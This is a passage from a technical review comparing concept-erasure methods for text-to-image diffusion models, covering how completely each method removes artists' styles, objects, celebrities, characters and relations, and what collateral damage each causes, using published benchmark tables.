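| Semantic Surgery | 92.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| HGSS | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 95.6 |

Ten of the twelve methods erase styles more completely than objects, with averages of 85% for styles and 74% for objects. The gap is small for the newest method, HGSS (Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery). *SPARE* (2026), which trains a LoRA, reports 100% for ten styles and 95.2% for ten kinds of object. Styles have no such advantage in preservation, since six of the twelve methods keep other styles better after erasing a style than they keep other objects after erasing an object, and the other six do the reverse.

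Some of the differences come from how Zhang, Fan and colleagues set up the methods. They used ESD-x for both styles and objects, although Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for objects. For UCE, they used the next style or object in alphabetical order as the anchor. Most of the figures in the 2026 table are older, since Dai and colleagues ran only Semantic Surgery and HGSS themselves.

Published figures for a single method can also differ considerably. For SAeUron on objects, Dai and colleagues list 78.8% erased, 95.5% of other objects kept and 95.6% of styles kept. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives 87.2%, 85.6% and 74.1% for nominally the same test. HGSS's 0.31-point lead over Semantic Surgery on the average of all six columns therefore means very little.

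A developer who receives requests from many artists will also need to erase styles one after another. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues did this with six styles, preservation generally got worse, and styles erased early partly came back. UCE's average preservation score dropped from 81% to 29% after the second request.

### The same comparison with real artists

In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) compared style and object erasure using the work of nine artists, including Cézanne, Jackson Pollock, Caravaggio and Kelly McKernan, and the ten ImageNet classes from the original ESD experiments. They restricted every method to the attention layers and added the same loss to each to preserve the model's prediction for an empty prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier still recognized the target after erasure, so lower is better.

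| Method | Style, SD 1.4 | Object, SD 1.4 | Style, SD 2 | Object, SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.9 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 91.3 |
| ESD | 7.0 | 15.2 | 29.2 | 25.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 21.6 | 7.2 | 37.0 | 15.5 |
| All but One | 15.9 | 32.1 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| CoreUnlearn | 7.9 | 9.4 | 31.4 | 17.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, styles lose their advantage over objects. Zhao and colleagues tested eight methods on this model, including four that are not in the table. Four of the eight erased styles more completely than objects, and the other four erased objects more completely. ESD's result depends on the additional loss. Without it, ESD left 13.9% of styles recognizable, compared with 9.2% of objects.

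On Stable Diffusion 2, all four methods left more of the style than of the object, even though the classifier had recognized styles less often before erasure. The UnlearnCanvas figures alone would have led a developer to expect the opposite.

### Two hundred artists on Flux

Fan and colleagues tested style erasure on a larger scale with FLUX.1. They took 200 artists from the work on MACE, erased the styles of 100 and checked whether the model could still imitate the other 100. *SELECT* (2025) describes a test of the same design, with five images per artist from each of five prompt templates, such as "Painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name.

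Fan and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched the artists' styles. A larger gap between the scores for kept and erased artists is better.

| Method | Erased artists | Kept artists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 0.32 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 |
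| EraseAnything++ | 20.71 | 27.32 | 6.61 |

The gap between the artists meant to be erased and those meant to be kept is close to zero for both Concept Ablation and ESD, but for opposite reasons. Concept Ablation left both groups at about 29, so it probably erased very little. ESD brought both down to about 20, so it damaged the two groups' styles about equally.

EraseAnything++ has the largest gap, 6.61, but this gap is hard to interpret because the results do not include unedited Flux. If the erased and kept artists both started at about 29, close to where Concept Ablation left them, then EraseAnything++ lowered the erased artists' scores by about 8 points and the kept artists' scores by about 2, which is fairly selective. If the erased artists already scored lower than the others, part of the gap existed before the edit.

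CLIP scores also cover a narrow range in practice. Unedited Flux scores only 30.87 on everyday captions that describe their pictures well, so a fall from 29 to 21 is larger than it looks. A picture that is still a painting continues to match part of the text, so a score of 21 does not mean that a fifth of the style remains. Because the scores are averages over 100 artists, a moderate change in every style could produce the same number as a complete change in half of them. Fan and colleagues' result shows that the edit is selective, but not how many of the 100 artists would still recognize their own style.

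In a smaller test on Flux, Fan and colleagues erased ten entities and ten "abstractions", a category that includes artistic styles. All nine methods did better on entities, with EraseAnything++ showing a gap of 14.5 for entities and 5.1 for abstractions. This doesn't support the idea that styles are easier to erase, but it doesn't prove that they are harder either, because CLIP may respond more strongly to a football than to brushwork.

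### What suits a style to erasure

Some features of artistic styles make them easier to erase. An artist's name means much the same thing in almost any prompt, and "painting" is an obvious anchor. A style also affects the whole picture, so a method doesn't have to locate it in the image, as MACE does for an airplane. Erasing it also doesn't leave part of the scene empty.

In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) provide some evidence that the scene survives when a style is erased. They tested eight methods on seven artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check whether the pictures still showed the objects in the prompt. Each method kept at least 90% of the objects.

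Researchers disagree about whether a neutral anchor is best. *SELECT* instead uses another recognizable style that differs clearly from the target in features such as brushwork, palette or medium. A related style is risky, as the failure to erase Monet with "impressionism" showed.

Despite these advantages, Zhang, Zhang and Liu argue that styles are poor targets for ordinary erasure. They replaced the original model's 16 cross-attention layers one at a time with their edited versions to see how much each layer contributed to the erasure. The most important layer accounted for 21% of the total effect for styles and 26% for objects. The difference is small, but it suggests that editing only a few layers will work less well for styles than for objects.

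Their results on side effects are more striking. For each target they examined 24 other concepts, of which eight were closely related to the target, eight moderately and eight distantly. If the damage were the same everywhere, each group would account for 33.3% of it. After the erasure of an object, close concepts accounted for 39.4% and distant ones for 29.4%. After the erasure of a style, the figures were 34.5% and 32.5%, which is almost even. A list of similar artists to preserve would therefore cover only about a third of the damage. (These are shares of the damage, so they do not show whether erasing a style does more harm overall.)

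*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports a similar pattern for named painters, using FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ. When its method, CARE, erased Van Gogh, pictures in the style of Monet had an FID of 2.4 and those in the style of Andy Warhol 8.6, although Monet's work is much closer to Van Gogh's. Warhol-style pictures also had the highest FID of the remaining painters when CARE erased Picasso or Monet. The differences in damage may therefore have more to do with the Warhol-style pictures themselves than with how similar they are to the erased style.

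### Artists who resemble each other

Similar artists are hard to separate, even though the damage is spread evenly. In their user study, Gandikota and colleagues paired Thomas Kinkade with Nicky Boehme and Kilian Eng with Jean Giraud, and on average the ratings for genuine work differed little within such pairs. To erase Kinkade and keep Boehme, a method must preserve a distinction that people can barely see. The model may lose Boehme's style, which nobody asked to erase, or it may keep so much that it can still produce pictures most people would accept as Kinkades.

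A style is also hard to separate from its usual subjects. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses a set of labels for each artist to judge what remains after erasure. Caravaggio's include "dramatic lighting" and "Baroque", which help to show whether the pictures have only shifted to a related style. Van Gogh's include "sunflower painting" and "cypress trees". A model without Van Gogh's style should still be able to paint sunflowers, so a weaker match to that label could mean either successful erasure or damage to something else.

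### Are styles easy, or only easy to test?

The evidence that styles are easier to erase than objects comes mainly from UnlearnCanvas, whose design favours styles. Its styles are deliberately distinct, and the model learned many of them under a single name and a fixed caption format. Stable Diffusion had already learned dogs and towers from varied captions, but it probably learned the styles Joy and Magic Cube only from the fine-tuning. Breaking the link between such a style and its name may therefore leave no other way to prompt for it. Real artists' styles are little easier to erase than objects, and on Stable Diffusion 2 they are harder.

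Tests with real artists tend to use the same few names, and results for one or two distinctive artists are a poor guide to how well a method erases other artists' styles. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) takes its ten artists from the original ESD experiments. It concentrates on Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan, partly because their work is so distinctive, and uses GPT-5 to judge whether the style remains. *TEA* (2026) tests the same two artists on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, and finds that one existing method, GLoCE, performs very differently on them. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erases only McKernan in its style test, but checks for damage to the styles of 24 other artists.

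The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. In Zhang, Zhang and Liu's comparison, MACE lowered the CLIP score for the style the most, and ESD-x produced the largest change on a measure designed for style. Their method, CAPE, which suppresses the style during generation, changed textures and brushwork the most.

Most importantly, nearly all of these tests name the artist. Someone can also ask for swirling brushstrokes and thick paint without mentioning Van Gogh, and judging by the arithmetic for UCE, editing his name would probably have little effect on such a prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Liu tried descriptions of this kind. Deleting the artist's name from prompts did not stop the imitation, since the name wasn't there, while CAPE suppressed the style in the examples they show. They give no figures for these prompts and did not try them on ESD, MACE or the other methods that edit the weights.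 On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the success of those methods is therefore well documented only for prompts that name the artist, such as "a Van Gogh painting".

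## How well are objects, people and characters erased?

Almost anyone can describe Superman without naming him, while describing a Van Gogh without using his name takes some knowledge of painting. If a prompt asks for a muscular man in blue tights and a red cape, an image model will probably draw Superman, even though the prompt contains only ordinary words. *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) tests its method on similar descriptions of Spider-Man and Super Mario, such as a cheerful plumber with a red cap and a bushy moustache. To prevent such pictures, an edit has to block the combination of features while still letting the model draw capes, tights and plumbers.

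These descriptions work because an entity has parts. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) shows failures in which some parts of an erased object also remain after an edit. Its method learns what to erase partly from reference images, which may not show features that are only loosely connected to the object's name.

An entity also occupies a region of the image, and other things may occupy the rest. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests images of two celebrities, where the edit should erase Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton and leave the other person unchanged. Most of the existing methods tested either changed the whole image or failed to suppress the target. This problem hardly arises with styles, since a painting normally has only one.

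### EMMA: the same concept named and described

The benchmark in *EMMA* (CVPR 2026) covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 painters' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of inappropriate content. Its "copyright" category contains only the logos, so the results for that category don't cover characters.

Some of the prompts name the target, either as a separate word or fused with another, as in "cutecat". Others use a synonym such as "kitten", or a short or long description that ChatGPT wrote without the name. A dog, for example, is described as a loyal companion that wags its tail and wants a walk. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers checked a sample of the descriptions by choosing the target from five options. They identified every object and logo, 93% of the celebrities and 80% of the painters.

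The table shows the percentage of images in which an automatic classifier still found the target, both for prompts that named it and for prompts that gave the long description. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Object named | Object described | Person named | Person described | Style named | Style described | Logo named | Logo described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
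| Unedited model | 94.3 | 76.8 | 89.7 | 7.5 | 67.8 | 10.9 | 42.7 | 15.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 78.8 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 27.3 | 17.6 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 |

Objects show the clearest gap between names and descriptions. After erasure with MACE, prompts that named the object produced it in only 1.4% of images, but prompts that described it still did so in 29.5%. MACE probably does well on names partly because the test used "sky" as the replacement concept for every object. UCE replaced "cat" with "animal", a category that includes cats.

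The figures for people look excellent, but the ones for descriptions mean very little because the unedited model drew the right person from a description only 7.5% of the time, which left almost nothing to erase. The human check suggests that the descriptions were good enough and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't turn a summary of someone's career into a face. A newer model with a better text encoder might be able to, which would make the test worth repeating.

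A described style appeared in 10.9% of images from the unedited model and 6.9% after MACE, so 63% of the original rate remained. For objects, the rate fell from 76.8% to 29.5%, so 38% remained. Descriptions therefore bring back objects far more often than styles, but MACE weakened the link between description and image more for objects. Logos were closer to styles, with 66% of the original rate remaining.

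A fifth method, Forget-Me-Not, ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had no measurable effect on objects. Inappropriate content was hard for every method to erase. After erasure with UCE, prompts that named such content still produced it in 37.6% of images, down from 52.9%.

Classifiers are less reliable on images from edited models. In a sample of images, the object classifier's labels overlapped with human labels by 97% for the unedited model but only 68% on average for models edited with ESD, UCE or MACE. The two alternatives, an image-captioning model and CLIP, did worse. An edited model may produce something halfway between a bicycle and an unidentifiable frame, and the classifier has to label it as one or the other.

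### What the edits did to similar things

*EMMA* also measures how often the model can still draw other concepts of the same kind. It uses a random selection and a set that resembles the target, again in percent:

| Method | Random objects | Similar objects | Random people | Similar people | Random styles | Similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.4 | 94.5 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
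| Concept Ablation | 94.4 | 94.2 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

After MACE erased an object, the model drew randomly chosen other objects almost as reliably as before but scored 15 points lower on similar ones. For example, the edited models had trouble drawing motorcycles after bicycles were erased.

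Erasing a style did much more damage overall. ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation all cut recognition of other, randomly chosen painters from 67.5% to 40% or less, and recognition of similar painters fell by only 11 to 13 points more. This fits Zhang, Zhang and Liu's finding that the damage is spread nearly evenly for styles.

The figures for people are harder to trust. Three of the four methods appear to have improved the model's likenesses of random other celebrities, by 8 to 11 points. There is no obvious reason why erasing Adele should improve likenesses of Tom Hanks, so differences of this size are probably due to the test as much as the methods.

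Erasure can change whom the model draws when a prompt asks only for "a person". *EMMA* compared these pictures with pictures of men and women, and found that ESD made them more similar to the pictures of men, whatever kind of concept it erased. *EMMA* also reports that ESD increased ethnic bias, but the paper's CLIP-based scores for Black and Asian people stayed level or moved towards less bias.

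### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: longer prompts and other languages

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) leaves out everyday objects because few developers would want to erase something as general as a car. Its 33 concepts are ten celebrities, ten pieces of intellectual property (characters such as Mickey Mouse and Pikachu), ten artists' styles and three kinds of inappropriate content.

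For each concept, a language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts, since real users tend to ask for more than "a photo of Mickey Mouse". Another 5,000 are translations, and an algorithm optimized 1,000 more to bring the erased concept back, for a total of about 16,000.

The first three columns below show how often, in percent, the target still appeared in response to the English prompts. The last three concern over-erasure. For each target, Moon and colleagues took the 100 entries in WordNet, a lexical database, with CLIP vectors closest to the target's, and measured how often the model could still draw them.

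| Method | People left | Characters left | Styles left | Words near people kept | Words near characters kept | Words near styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SD 1.5 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 69.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 | 37.8 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 55.2 | 67.6 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 20.4 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
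| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 50.3 | 69.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 12.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 23.0 | 37.1 | 33.7 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 38.3 | 46.9 |

UCE left styles in 36.3% of images in Moon and colleagues' test but in only 4.7% in *EMMA*. The two tests use different prompts and score the images differently. *EMMA* uses a classifier that assigns each image to one of 129 styles, whereas Moon and colleagues show a vision-language model three images from the unedited model and ask whether the concept is present in a new one. A picture that still looks somewhat like a Monet could easily be classified as another painter's work in *EMMA* but count as a Monet in Moon and colleagues' test. The vision-language model was right about 83% of the time in trials on characters and styles, compared with a reported 98% for the face detector used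 on celebrities.

Over-erasure can affect concepts that share little with the target but its colour. The unedited model drew a recognizable banana in eight of ten attempts. After Pikachu, who is yellow, was erased, that fell to two with ESD, four with MACE and six with UCE. MACE's bananas were also the wrong colour. Receler, which erased characters most completely, produced one recognizable banana in ten attempts and no recognizable Mickey Mouse.

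Translating prompts was a weak way around erasure. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Erased characters still appeared in 1.6% of these images with ESD and 1.4% with UCE. Both rates were lower than in English, though the unedited model also produced the characters less often. The main exception was Concept Ablation on people, where the rate rose from 2.2% in English to 12.8%. An edit tied to a celebrity's name would probably still apply in these five languages, because they all use the Latin alphabet and usually spell the name as English does, so Japanese or Arabic would be a harder test.

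### Do people and characters fare worse than styles?

When prompts name the target, a given method usually erases people and characters at least as completely as styles. All seven methods that Moon and colleagues tested erased people better than styles, and all except Safe Latent Diffusion also erased characters better than styles. In *EMMA*, UCE and MACE did better on people, while ESD and Concept Ablation did better on styles. Everyday objects tend to be erased less well than styles, as they were in UnlearnCanvas.

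One likely reason is that a slightly different nose and jaw make a different person, while a painting can lose much of Van Gogh's manner and still remind people of him. A celebrity's name is also further than a style from its anchor, the related generic concept that replaces it. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* compares the keys and values for targets and anchors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for 50 celebrities and 0.65 for 50 styles, so replacing a name with its anchor makes a bigger change for a celebrity.

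Erasing people can look more successful than it is, because a face detector can't recognize anyone in an image without a face. Without an anchor, ESD sometimes removes the whole person, not just the identity. *TEA* reports that after ESD erased between one and ten celebrities, only 66% to 74% of the images for those names contained a detectable face, compared with more than 98% for UCE.

Erasing a person can do more or less harm to neighbouring concepts than erasing a style, depending on what counts as a neighbour. In *EMMA*, where a painter's neighbours are other painters, erasing styles did far more damage. Erasing people did more damage in Moon and colleagues' test, which counts nearby words of any kind as neighbours. In that test, ESD erased people and styles about equally well, but the model kept 42% of its original success on words near the people and 55% on words near the styles.

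It can also be hard to predict which other people's pictures will be damaged. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* compared pictures of four other celebrities after an existing method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee, and Tom Cruise's changed the most. His also changed the most when AdaVD erased Marilyn Monroe, whom he resembles even less.

Researchers often measure each kind of target differently, which limits comparisons like these. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) adds a measure specific to each kind. For celebrities, a vision-language model has to name the person, and for objects and characters, CLIP chooses from 200 candidates. For styles, the added measure is a rating of how attractive the image is. A model could do well on this rating while still imitating the artist perfectly.

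### One name is a poor handle

*A Concept is More Than a Word* attributes many failures to representing a target by one keyword. "Barack Obama" is one text vector, but many others also produce pictures of him. When random noise altered a prompt's vector, the model often still drew the target. Erasing a single keyword therefore misses other descriptions of the target and damages neighbouring concepts, as UCE's arithmetic predicts.

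The proposed remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the name in many contexts. Besides replacing "Barack Obama" with "a man", it replaces "Barack Obama waving" with "a man waving". For methods that train the model's predictions, the erasure loss becomes the average over contexts k of

‖ε_θ(z, t, k + c_T) − ε₀(z, t, k + c_A)‖²

where "+" means combining the context and the concept in one prompt. Since the waving appears on both sides, the model has no reason to change it. A language model suggests the contexts, and the method keeps only those from which the original model reliably draws the target.

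This does not work for methods like UCE that edit the cross-attention matrices directly, because the text encoder mixes "waving" into the surrounding vectors and the edit erases some of the waving too. Diversified Unlearning instead mixes the vectors for the name with those for related concepts, such as "an actor", giving the name 99.9% of the weight. When the name had only 90%, the model lost much more of its ability to draw other people.

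The main test involved erasing ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the named person, and the ratings were rescaled to 0–100. Low scores are better for the erased celebrities, and high scores are better for 15 other celebrities who were not erased. AP, AGE and ACE are newer erasure methods.

| Method | Erased people, keyword | Erased people, diversified | Other people, keyword | Other people, diversified |
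|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 | 31.42 | 24.40 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 | 76.72 | 75.05 |

Resemblance to the erased celebrities fell for every method, and by more than half for ESD, AP and ACE. The effect on other people was mixed. AP improved from 15 to 51, but UCE got worse by seven points.

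Diversification helped less with Mario. It reduced the resemblance from 12.70 to 8.60 for AP and from 11.03 to 6.00 for AGE, but for UCE the resemblance rose from 21.78 to 26.58. More elaborate contexts don't always help. When the method erased the actor Henry Cavill, the most complicated prompts worked less well than moderately detailed ones, perhaps because details such as a bridge at dawn and a second man left less room in the picture for Cavill.

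A more serious limitation is that every one of these contexts still contains the name. Diversified Unlearning teaches the model to avoid Mario in many situations when he is named, but not when he is described as a moustached plumber in a red cap. *A Concept is More Than a Word* tested prompts that evoke Mario without naming him. AP's resemblance score was 38.13, and diversification lowered it only to 33.75. Diversification therefore makes erasure more reliable when a prompt names the target, but does little about indirect descriptions.

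Some models don't identify people by name, so there is no name to diversify. Arc2Face, for example, generates a person from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a face, instead of a prompt. *PIU* (2026) erases someone from Arc2Face by fine-tuning a few cross-attention layers to steer that person's embedding towards an anchor.

### Einstein, Merkel and their neighbours on Flux

Flux-type models have more capable text encoders, but the tests of identity erasure on them still mostly use names. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, erased two people and two cartoon characters from FLUX.1, one at a time. Their method trains a LoRA to minimize

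max(0, d₊ − η d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance between the edited model's velocity for the target prompt and the original model's velocity for the anchor, and d₋ is the distance between that same edited velocity and the original model's velocity for the target. The loss pulls the edited model's prediction towards the anchor and away from the target until d₊ is small enough compared with d₋. Training covers several early generation steps of the same picture together and takes under 90 seconds for each of these targets.

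The table shows the percentage of 100 images in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, still recognized the target. It also shows the average for three other people or characters that should remain. These are Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama for Einstein and Merkel, and Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy for Stitch and Son Goku. EraseFlow is an earlier method that trains on whole generation paths.

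| Method | Einstein left | Others kept | Merkel left | Others kept | Stitch left | Others kept | Son Goku left | Others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 | 54.7 | 0 | 68.3 | 0 | 91.7 | 2 | 70.7 |
| UCE | 0 | 77.3 | 0 | 73.0 | 0 | 95.3 | 1 | 95.3 |
| EraseFlow | 2 | 58.0 | 0 | 16.7 | 8 | 86.0 | 2 | 67.7 |
| GEM | 1 | 83.0 | 0 | 74.7 | 0 | 93.0 | 1 | 77.0 |

All the methods removed nearly all recognizable images of their targets, so they differ mainly in what else they removed. EraseFlow erased Merkel perfectly, but afterward the model could draw the other three politicians only one time in six. GEM was best at preserving people who weren't targeted, and UCE was best for characters. After GEM erased Son Goku, only 34% of the images of Naruto, another anime hero, were still recognizable.

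UCE was less successful in a small test in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, also on FLUX, where it left its three targets recognizable in 33% of images and failed to erase Mickey Mouse. ESD erased all three but changed Donald Duck considerably. UCE must be adapted before it can edit FLUX, so the two tests may have used different versions. The paper describes preserving close peers, such as Will Smith when Obama is erased, as an unsolved problem.

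Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, repeated the GEM experiments with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge because Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer available to them. GEM left Einstein recognizable in 10% of images instead of 1%, and the average for the other three people rose from 83.0% to 93.3%. It would explain both increases if Qwen recognizes people more readily than Gemini. In one sample image, GEM had kept Einstein's hair and moustache, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether the man is still Einstein.

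Leghettas and Püschel's own method, BEM, replaces GEM's loss with one that learns separate penalties for errors in the direction of the concept and for other errors. It removed Einstein from all 100 images. However, recognition of Mandela fell to 21%, compared with 81% after GEM, while Clinton stayed at 97% and Obama at 100%. They suggest that erasing Einstein so completely also removed facial features he shares with Mandela. The average for the three was still 72.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss how poorly the model now drew Mandela.

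## Can a relation such as hugging be erased?

Tests so far suggest that current methods erase relations less completely than entities. The size of the difference is unclear, and none of the tests gives a separate figure for hugging. In the most direct comparison, researchers erased ten relations, including hugging, from Flux and compared the results with those for ten entities and ten "abstractions".

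### Ten of each on Flux

The test comes from the January 2025 preprint of *EraseAnything*, which lists these concepts and prompt templates:

| Category | Template | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A photo of [entity] | Cat, dog, celebrity, fruit, shoes, ball, airplane, car, building, tower |
| Abstraction | An art in the style of [abstraction] | Picasso, Dalí, Monet, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Kahlo, Munch, Leonardo, explosions, environmental simulation |
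| Relation | A [relation] B | Hug, kiss, hold, shake hands, back to back, jump, burrow, on, in, amidst |

Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to nine methods in *EraseAnything++*. They used CLIP to score images of the erased concept, its synonyms, and concepts that should remain. As in their test with artists, a larger gap between the scores for kept and erased concepts is better. The table shows seven of the nine methods.

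| Method | Entity gap | Abstraction gap | Relation gap | Erased relations | Kept concepts | Synonyms of the relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 9.4 | −2.7 | 0.9 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| ESD-x | 10.8 | −2.7 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| ESD-u | 11.9 | −1.5 | 1.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| UCE | 7.2 | −2.4 | −1.3 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| MACE | 11.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
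| EraseAnything | 14.2 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 19.3 |
| EraseAnything++ | 14.5 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

For all nine methods, the gap between the scores for kept and erased concepts is 7 to 10 points larger for entities than for relations. It is also slightly larger for relations than for abstractions. With EraseAnything++, the difference between entities and relations comes mostly from the erased concepts, which score 12.4 for entities and 18.5 for relations. Kept concepts score similarly, at 26.9 for entities and 25.6 for relations.

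The tolerance setting in EraseAnything++, which limits how much a training step may harm preservation, doesn't explain the difference. Across the five values Fan and colleagues tried, the relation gap stayed between 6.2 and 7.1, and the entity gap between 12.8 and 14.5.

The older methods may look worse here than they should. To run ESD, UCE and MACE on Flux, the *EraseAnything* preprint changed them to train the queries and keys in the double-stream blocks, which they were not designed to edit. UCE was affected most. It lowered the score for erased relations to 18.9, almost as low as EraseAnything did, but its score for kept concepts, 17.6, is the lowest of all. A later study, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), left UCE out because it severely distorted Flux's images.

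### Why a small gap may not mean failure

Perfectly erasing a relation should produce a smaller gap than perfectly erasing an entity. Suppose an unrelated picture scores 12 and a perfect match scores 27. In "a photo of a dog", the dog accounts for all 15 points of the difference, so erasing it perfectly gives a gap of 15.

Suppose that the boy, the dog and the hug in "a boy hugging a dog" contribute 5 points each. If a method erases only the hug, as it should, the picture still scores 22 because the boy and the dog remain, and the gap is only 5. A gap of 7.1 would be suspicious, since it would mean that the method had also damaged the boy or the dog.

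These numbers are invented. The real contributions are unknown and depend on what replaced A and B in the template. If the prompts used the bare letters, they contained no boy or dog for CLIP to match. But if the prompts named two participants, much of the 6-point difference between erased entities and erased relations could come from participants who were supposed to stay in the image.

The scores for synonyms raise a similar doubt. After Concept Ablation erased an entity, the entity scored 14.8 but its synonyms scored 27.3, so using a different word largely brought it back. For relations, the two scores were 22.7 and 23.1. The method may treat a relation and its synonyms alike, or the score may hardly change whether the relation is there or not. The second explanation seems more likely for Concept Ablation, because its kept concepts scored only 23.6.

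The result is clearer for EraseAnything++, where synonyms of the erased relations scored 19.1, well below the 25.6 for kept concepts. Its training pushes the target away from a synonym, so the erasure can be expected to cover at least some other words for a hug.

### Two papers, two scales

The scores for kept concepts have a more basic problem. The *EraseAnything* preprint reports results for two methods, and the later paper repeats both. The scores for erased entities and relations are identical in the two papers, but the scores for kept concepts are very different:

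| Method and category | Kept, preprint | Kept, later paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation, entities | 89.2 | 24.2 | 65.0 |
| Concept Ablation, abstractions | 88.3 | 23.1 | 65.2 |
| Concept Ablation, relations | 88.6 | 23.6 | 65.0 |
| EraseAnything, entities | 91.7 | 26.7 | 65.0 |
| EraseAnything, abstractions | 90.5 | 25.7 | 64.8 |
| EraseAnything, relations | 90.2 | 25.2 | 65.0 |

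Both papers report these figures as classification accuracies in percent. That makes sense for the preprint, where it would mean that about 90% of the kept concepts are still recognizable. In the later paper, it would mean that the edited models fail to draw three quarters of the kept concepts. The later figures look more like CLIP scores, which are around 31 for unedited Flux on everyday captions, though a change of metric would be unlikely to lower four different figures by exactly 65.0 points.

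This problem doesn't affect the comparison between categories, because lowering every kept score by the same amount doesn't change which category has the larger gap. For EraseAnything, the entity gap exceeds the relation gap by 7.4 points on either scale. But the shift does change the size of each gap and can change its sign. With the preprint's kept scores, EraseAnything's relation gap would be 71.8 instead of 6.8, and Concept Ablation's would be 65.9 instead of 0.9. ESD-u's −1.5 for abstractions therefore isn't evidence that the edited model draws erased concepts better than kept ones.

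### Four relation images in ten

Jiang and colleagues built a method for bringing erased concepts back on Flux, but they first measured how much of each target remained without it. They used the same ten entities and ten relations as the preprint. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP still classified the images as the target:

| Category | After Concept Ablation | After EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|
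| Entities | 49.3 | 25.4 |
| Abstractions | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Relations | 49.9 | 40.4 |

EraseAnything left relations recognizable far more often than entities. Concept Ablation left both recognizable in about half the images, so it erased relations about as well as entities. But in Fan and colleagues' scores, Concept Ablation had a gap of 9.4 for entities and 0.9 for relations.

The rates also conflict with those in the preprint, if both papers report accuracies. For EraseAnything, the preprint gives 12.5% for erased entities and 18.4% for erased relations, about half the rates Jiang and colleagues found. For Concept Ablation on entities, the preprint gives 14.8%, while Jiang and colleagues found 49.3%.

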